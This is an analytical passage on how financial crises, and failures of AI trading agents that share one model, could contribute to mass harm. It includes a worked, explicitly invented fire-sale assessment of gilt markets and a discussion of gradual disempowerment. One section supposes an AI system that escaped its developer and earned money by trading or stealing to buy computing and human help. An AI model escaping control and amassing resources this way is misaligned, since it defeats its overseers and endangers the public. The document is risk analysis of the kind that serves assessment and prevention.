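Losing a job still harms a worker's health, and earlier studies found that it raises the risk of death. The comparison between areas also leaves out nationwide harm, such as stress from the fall in share prices. A larger crisis might have a different effect. The paper cites a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, in which small recessions coincided with fewer deaths and large ones with more. The Great Depression does not fit that pattern well, because American life expectancy rose between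 1929 and 1933, although suicides increased.

In poorer countries, a fall in income can leave a family without food or medical care. Friedman and Schady, in *How many infants likely died in Africa* (2012), used records of 639,000 births in 30 sub-Saharan countries to measure how an infant's risk of death changed with national income. They applied this relationship to the growth the region lost in the crisis and estimated that 28,000 to 50,000 more infants died in 2009 than otherwise would have, most of them girls.

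The estimate is calculated from past patterns, not counted from actual deaths, so it would be wrong if the 2009 slowdown affected families differently from earlier ones. But even the low estimate is 560 times California's threshold of 50 people. The crisis would not have met the legal definition, because no frontier model existed and the deaths did not come from a single incident. An assessor who looked only at the country where the crisis began would have missed these deaths and might have concluded that the crisis reduced mortality.

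### What financial crises do to politics

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) studied how people voted after financial crises in 20 democracies. Their data covered more than 800 elections between 1870 and 2014 and more than 100 crises, according to VoxEU's *The political aftermath of financial crises*. On average, the far-right share of the vote rose by about 30% in the five years after a crisis, for example from 10% of the vote to 13%. They did not find a similar change after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not begin in finance.

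One possible reason is that voters see a financial crisis as somebody's fault and resent bank rescues. The study cannot prove this, and the countries that had financial crises may have differed in other ways.

In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues tested this in more detail in Germany, where the failure of a large bank, Danatbank, set off a national banking crisis in July 1931. They compared places with different links to the bank. The Nazi vote rose more in places that the failure hit harder, especially in cities with a history of antisemitism. After the Nazis took power, the harder-hit places also had more pogroms and deportations.

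VoxEU's *How failing banks paved Hitler's path to power* compares falls in income linked to two large banks, Danatbank and Dresdner, with falls from other causes. A fall of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was associated with a 4.3% rise in Nazi support when it was linked to the banks and a 1.1% rise otherwise. Exposure to the failing banks also increased Nazi support in ways lost income did not explain.

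The German case is the best evidence that a banking crisis can contribute to mass death, but the crisis was only one of many causes. The Nazis had already won 18% of the vote in September 1930, ten months before Danatbank failed. Their rise also depended on the defeat of 1918, a weak constitution and the decisions of the politicians who made Hitler chancellor. Most of the crises that Funke and his co-authors studied did not end in dictatorship.

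### How finance could contribute to something worse

A long payment failure could stop food and medicine from reaching people even if warehouses were full. Shops hold limited stock, and suppliers may refuse to deliver if they don't expect to be paid.

The closest large test came in November 2016, when India's government cancelled banknotes worth 86% of the cash in circulation. Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the cancellation reduced economic activity by at least 2 percentage points in that quarter. People suffered, but there was no famine, partly because they could buy on credit or pay electronically. The argument about supply chains is therefore weak unless electronic payments and cash fail together and the government cannot organise deliveries itself.

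A financial crisis can also leave a government with less money and public trust when another disaster happens. Suppose a country has a financial crisis in 8% of years and some other large disaster in 2% of years. If the two are unrelated, they will occur in the same year about once in 600 years. If a common cause makes the disaster ten times as likely during a crisis, they will coincide about once in 60 years.

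AI could be such a common cause. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of researchers wrote for governments in January 2025, warned that finance, healthcare and other critical sectors could fail at the same time if they all relied on a few AI systems with the same flaw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) examines how AI agents can cause harm together by failing to coordinate, fighting or colluding, even if each seems safe when tested alone. It uses the 2010 flash crash as an example of agents destabilising one another. The crash supports the point about interaction, but it was contained, so it is weak evidence that such interactions can cause a catastrophe.

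Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that catastrophe could build up gradually as well as come from one decisive event, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable AI. Many smaller disruptions, including economic ones, could weaken institutions until an otherwise manageable shock caused a collapse.

Whether damage accumulates in this way depends on how fast societies repair it. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and the institutions collapse if the total reaches 60. If the country repairs half of the outstanding damage each year, the total never goes above 20. If it repairs only a tenth, the total passes 60 in the ninth year. Kasirzadeh's argument fails where repair is quick, as it was after most trading accidents of the past 20 years. It is stronger for public trust, which regulators cannot restore with a new rule.

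### Gaining control through markets

An AI system that escaped its developer would need money for computers and people's help, and it could try to earn it by trading. At a return of 20% a year, $10 million would grow to only about $62 million in ten years. If the system doubled its money every year, it would have about $10 billion. But returns like that become harder to earn as a fund grows, because its own orders move prices against it. Brokers must also check who their customers are, and courts can freeze accounts. These obstacles would matter much less if people willingly traded on the system's behalf, or if it stole the money.

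The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that experts disagree about how likely this is. Models have become much more capable since then, so its assessment of their abilities may already be out of date.

People might also lose control without any system escaping. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, companies and governments would have less reason to respond to what people wanted. Wages would make up a smaller share of income, so markets would produce less for ordinary households. Those who controlled the AI could use their wealth to influence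 the laws that might otherwise correct the problem.

All of this could happen without a crash, while prices stayed steady, banks kept lending and payments kept working. An assessor who looked only for financial failures would find nothing wrong. Warning signs would include a long fall in workers' share of income and growing amounts of property controlled by AI systems that no person can overrule.

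The argument's weakest step is the assumption that people would not use their votes and property rights to keep their share. Norway earns large sums from oil without most of its citizens' labour, yet its government saves much of the money for the public. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and that many other oil states have treated their citizens much worse.

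### What survives a crash

A crash destroys no factories, farmland or skills, which is the best reason to doubt that a crash alone could be a catastrophe. Shares and loans are claims on somebody else's property or income, and governments can rewrite those claims.

In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank. Sound banks began to reopen a week later, and by the end of the month people had returned more than half the cash they had withdrawn in the panic. That June, Congress cancelled clauses in private and public contracts that promised payment in gold.

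In June 1948 West Germany replaced its currency and reduced most savings to about 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones. Industrial production rose by about half in the next six months, though American aid and the end of many price controls also helped. In 2013 Cyprus closed its banks for nearly two weeks and took almost half of the uninsured deposits at its largest bank to rebuild the bank's equity. The country had a severe recession but later recovered.

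Even if farms and food stocks survive a crisis, people may be unable to eat. About 2 to 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. In Sen's account, wartime inflation had raised food prices far beyond what rural workers could afford. Other historians think the harvest was worse than the official figures showed. The famine did not begin with a financial crash, but if Sen is even partly right, millions can die because they can no longer afford the food that exists. Governments can prevent this by giving people money or food, if they act quickly enough.

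Rewriting claims also requires a working government, reliable records of who owns what, and enough public trust for people to accept their losses. Roosevelt had all of these in 1933. A cyberattack could make bank records unreliable, and a government that had already lost public trust might be unable to impose losses on savers without violence.

A state can also take back property from an AI system only while people control the state and can do without the system. If the same system ran the power grid, the payment network and much of the government, officials might have the legal right to seize its assets but no safe way to do it. The reassuring examples of 1933 and 1948 do not cover that situation, because people were still making the decisions in both.

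## A worked assessment of one AI trading failure

The event in this assessment is invented. At 3 p.m. on a Monday, a false report claims that the British government will borrow far more than planned. AI agents at many funds, all running on the same model, misread the report as official and sell £20 billion of assets. Prices fall 2% by the close, and the Treasury denies the report the next morning.

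Human traders think AI agents that trade autonomously are still a long way off (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). It is easier to imagine traders sharing models. EconoTimes reports that Barr warned in November about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

Every number below is an assumption. Holdings and leverage are what the funds have left after the agents' sales, valued at the old price.

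| Input | Assumed value | Where a real assessor would look |
|---|---|---|
| First fall in prices | 2% | Trade records, timed against the report |
| How alike the agents are | Enough to sell £20 billion together | Firms' lists of AI suppliers, and how closely their trades match |
| Funds' holdings | Shares, £200 billion of bonds or £350 billion of bonds | Trade reports and funds' returns to regulators |
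| Leverage | 1 for shares, 4 for bonds | Records of repo and other loans |
| When funds must sell | As soon as leverage passes 4 | Loan contracts and fund rules |
| Price impact | 0.1% per £1 billion sold | Trade records from earlier heavy selling |
| Time between rounds of selling | One trading day | Deadlines for margin calls |
| Lenders' terms | Unchanged | Daily repo data |
| Banks' leverage | 20, with no spare equity | Banks' accounts and regulatory returns |
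| Payments | Working normally | Payment operators' logs and records of failed settlements |

The Bank of England tracks gilts using two of these sources: trade reports that firms file under the MiFID II rules, and its own data on sterling money markets, which cover repo. Outsiders usually see only the published totals.

The hardest input to find is how similar the agents are. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, proposes measuring this as the average correlation between the trades of every pair of agents. The measure counts trades that agents carry out, not those they recommend, because approval rules and limits stop some recommendations from reaching the market. Regulators would first need to know which trades came from an agent. According to Business Quarter, firms still have to establish which system started a transaction and on whose authority.

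### Shares bought without borrowing

Suppose the funds own shares and have no debt, so no lender can demand cash overnight. Prices recover on Tuesday morning after the denial. The agents sold £20 billion of shares at an average of 1% below the old price, so the funds' investors lose about £200 million if the funds buy the shares back at the old price. At leverage of 1 the feedback factor is zero, so nobody else has to sell, and the failure stays contained without help from an authority.

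The headline fall in the market is a poor starting point for an assessment. If the whole share market is worth £2.5 trillion, a 2% fall takes £50 billion off its value, which is 250 times what the funds lost.

### £200 billion of bonds at leverage 4

Now suppose the funds hold £200 billion of long-term government bonds, funded by £150 billion of debt and £50 billion of equity. Their lenders value the bonds at Monday's closing price, which was set before the denial. To return to leverage of 4, the funds must sell £12 billion of bonds on Tuesday, which lowers prices by another 1.2%.

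This assessment assumes that buyers wait even after the denial, because they know that forced sales are coming. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, found that hedge funds appear to have delayed buying gilts in 2022 to catch the lowest price.

The feedback factor is 3 × 0.001 × 200, or 0.6, so the total fall settles near 2% ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 5%. The funds sell about £30 billion and lose about £10 billion, a fifth of their equity, but they can still repay their lenders in full.

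If a one-percentage-point rise in yields lowers the price of these bonds by 15%, a 5% fall in price raises yields by about a third of a percentage point. A rise that lasted a few days would do little harm, but one that lasted for weeks could make new mortgages more expensive. The failure is therefore probably contained, although the assessor should check mortgage offers a month later.

The table shows how the fall develops, alongside the case in which the funds hold £350 billion of bonds.

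| Rounds of forced selling | Total fall with £200 billion of bonds | Total fall with £350 billion of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 (Tuesday) | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 2 (Wednesday) | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 3 (Thursday) | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| 5 (the next Monday) | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| 9 (the next Friday) | 5.0% | 25.2% |

Dividing each day's price fall by the previous day's shows whether the selling is growing or dying out. With £200 billion of bonds, the ratio is 0.6, so the selling is dying out. Checking the ratio helps an assessor avoid closing the case after a 2% fall, when the Treasury denies the report, or predicting a collapse because prices fall for three more days.

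### £350 billion of bonds at leverage 4

With £350 billion of bonds, the feedback factor is 1.05. Each price fall is 5% larger than the one before, so under the formula prices keep falling until a new buyer arrives.

The formula treats the funds' holdings as fixed. If the funds completed every sale at a price impact of 0.1% per £1 billion, they would have fewer bonds to sell in each round, and the fall would stop by itself at about 12%. It would continue past that point only if buyers withdrew as fast as the funds' holdings shrank. Something like this happened in 2022, when gilt prices fell sharply although the funds had completed few sales. The rest of this case assumes that buyers withdraw in this way again and that the funds still hold most of their bonds.

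An assessor who tested the funds one at a time would miss the effect of the other funds' sales. Every fund would pass, because a fund with leverage of 4 loses only 8% of its equity when prices fall 2%. The assessor could not detect the mistake from Monday's prices either, because they are the same as in the £200 billion case.

### From the funds to lenders and borrowers

A fall of 25% wipes out the funds' equity, and lenders lose money on any further fall. The formula does not show where the fall stops, so the table uses 30%, which is less than 30-year index-linked gilts fell in 2022. The other assumptions are that British banks made all the loans, that they replace half of their loss with new equity, and that half of the cut in their assets is credit to households and firms.

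| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders' loss | £262.5 billion of debt − £245 billion of bonds | £17.5 billion |
| Loss left after new equity | Half of £17.5 billion | £8.75 billion |
| Fall in banks' assets | £8.75 billion × 20 | £175 billion |
| Fall in credit to households and firms | Half of £175 billion | £88 billion |
| Effect on total borrowing | £88 billion ÷ £6 trillion | 1.5% lower |
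| Effect on economic growth | 1.5 × 0.44 | 0.6 percentage points lower |

The last step uses Greenlaw and colleagues' very rough American estimate. In an economy that produces £3 trillion a year, 0.6 points is about £19 billion of lost output. The calculation leaves out the higher cost of mortgages while bond prices are low, which could do more harm than the banks' losses. Even so, the likely result is a mild recession or a year of weak growth. Either would be far smaller than the 10% fall in output that Barro and Ursúa call a disaster.

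Banks with enough spare equity might not cut credit at all. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that euro area banks have "sizeable capital headroom" but that their strong links with other financial firms could hurt them. The International Monetary Fund gave a similar warning in October about hedge funds and the banks that lend to them, according to *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026).

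The time available for a backstop depends on how long each round of selling takes. At one round a day, the funds' equity lasts until the Friday of the second week. A central bank that needed three trading days to act, as in 2022, could step in on Thursday, with prices down 8.6%. If lenders and funds automated the whole process and each round took an hour, the equity would run out after about nine hours of trading.

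Delay also makes the rescue larger. On Monday evening, about £5 billion of new equity would return the funds to leverage of 4 without any forced sales. By Thursday they would need about £23 billion. If the central bank acted on Thursday, the assessor should record the failure as contained only because of a rescue.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the £200 billion case, where the total fall is 5%, and changes one input at a time. The first fall stays at 2% except in the top row.

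| Input | Total fall if the input is halved | Total fall if it is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| First fall, which depends on how alike the agents are | 2.5% | 10% |
| Time between rounds | 5%, but sooner | 5%, but later |
| Bonds held | 2.9% | Does not settle |
| Price impact | 2.9% | Does not settle |
| Leverage | 2.5% | Does not settle |

Funding terms can matter even more. If lenders reduced the leverage they allow from 4 to 3, the fall would grow from 5% to almost 12%. The Bank of England has some evidence that they might. When it asked firms how they would respond to a severe shock, banks said they would raise repo haircuts, shorten loans and lend more selectively. But if the funds' contracts let leverage rise to 7.5 before they had to sell, a 2% fall would force no sales, even with £350 billion of bonds. An assessor should therefore read those contracts before doing any calculations.

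The price impact is also very uncertain. Pinter and colleagues found that forced sales lowered gilt prices by about 10% in 2022. Pension schemes and their funds sold about £37 billion, which implies a fall of roughly 0.27% per £1 billion sold. This estimate is crude because some of those sales came after prices had hit bottom. But at 0.27%, the feedback factor in the £200 billion case would be 1.6, and that market would be unstable too.

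The feedback factor also equals price impact × debt × leverage, which is useful because debt is often easier to observe than holdings. Hedge funds' net borrowing in gilt repo was about £85 billion in June 2026, according to the Bank of England. With a price impact of 0.1% per £1 billion, leverage of 4 would give a factor of 0.34 and a total fall of 3%. Leverage of 10 would give a factor of 0.85 and a total fall of 13%. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing how much equity the funds have as well as how much they have borrowed.

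Doubling each input may understate the importance of AI, because the similarity between agents could vary by much more than a factor of two. If 100 agents place orders of similar size, their combined order is typically about eight times larger when the correlation between their trades is 0.68 than when they trade independently. The prediction-market study of language models implied that correlation. This could turn an initial fall of 0.25% into one of 2%.

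Speed can matter as well, because sales are harder for a market to absorb when they arrive together. The Bank of England found that hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts in spring 2026 as pension funds and insurers had sold before the 2022 rescue, but over a month instead of a week. The market coped in 2026, unlike in 2022, but willing buyers and better-prepared pension funds also helped, so speed does not explain the whole difference. Still, if faster agents doubled the price impact, the fall in the £200 billion case would no longer settle.

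Leverage, funding terms and the number of buyers still deserve the most weight. They determine whether a market can recover from a 2% fall, whatever caused it, while banks' spare equity largely determines whether borrowers suffer. The BIS lists conditions for a crisis like the one in 2022, such as leverage and slow access to cash, and none of them requires AI. Investors can also act alike without AI. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* found that three firms accounted for more than 70% of the gilts that pension funds, their LDI funds and insurers sold to the main dealers.

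Authorities can also change ordinary inputs such as leverage. A minimum repo haircut of 25% would limit leverage on a repo-funded bond to 4 to 1. Zero haircuts let hedge funds borrow the full value of a government bond, and the Bank of England's *FSR press conference transcript* (2025) includes a question about a call from the head of the BIS to end them. The Bank is preparing changes to the gilt repo market to limit the risks from leveraged hedge funds, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*.

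### Scenarios based on past events

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, bases four AI scenarios on past events.

| Scenario | Main past events | Projected result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven cyberattack on a very large bank | Earlier data breaches and the ICBC attack | Direct losses of $1–2 billion or more, and several days of disruption |
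| Deposit run made worse by AI | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 25–40% of deposits leave in 12 hours |
| Similar trading models sell together | 2010 flash crash and August 2024 | Share prices fall 10–12% in a day |
| Failure of an AI or cloud provider | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Several very large banks disrupted at once |

In the trading scenario, which is close to the event assessed here, banks and hedge funds use similar language models to judge the news, and a false AI-generated report makes the models sell. The projected fall is based on that of 5 August 2024, when investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen rushed to close their positions and Japan's TOPIX share index lost 12%. Rodríguez Fernández considers a similar fall plausible "if markets respond similarly".

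A real event such as the fall of August 2024 includes the responses of frightened people, bargain hunters and exchanges, all of which the feedback formula leaves out. The formula can also give a precise answer based on a poor guess about price impact.

But the trading scenario stops at the fall in prices. Rodríguez Fernández describes elsewhere in the paper how margin calls and cautious lenders can spread a shock, but the scenario does not calculate how much investors would have to sell or how much credit would shrink. A 10% fall could therefore match either the harmless case with shares or an early stage of the £350 billion case. The Japanese market recovered within a week of its 12% fall in 2024, which the size of the fall alone would not have suggested.

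The deposit scenario also depends on an unstated assumption that the run would be much worse than Silicon Valley Bank's. That bank lost about 25% of its deposits in a day, when 94% of them were uninsured. Only 60% of deposits are uninsured at the bank in the scenario, so the same behaviour by uninsured depositors would remove about 16%, but even the low projection is 25%. The paper does not show how much of the difference comes from AI.

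An assessor can use a past event to check the formula. The feedback factor would have to be about 0.82 to turn a first fall of 2% into one of 11%, the middle of the Funcas range. At leverage of 4 and a price impact of 0.1% per £1 billion, the funds would need to hold about £270 billion of the falling asset. If the assessor found from regulators' records that they held only £100 billion, the formula would give a fall of less than 3%, and the assessor would need another reason to expect 11%.
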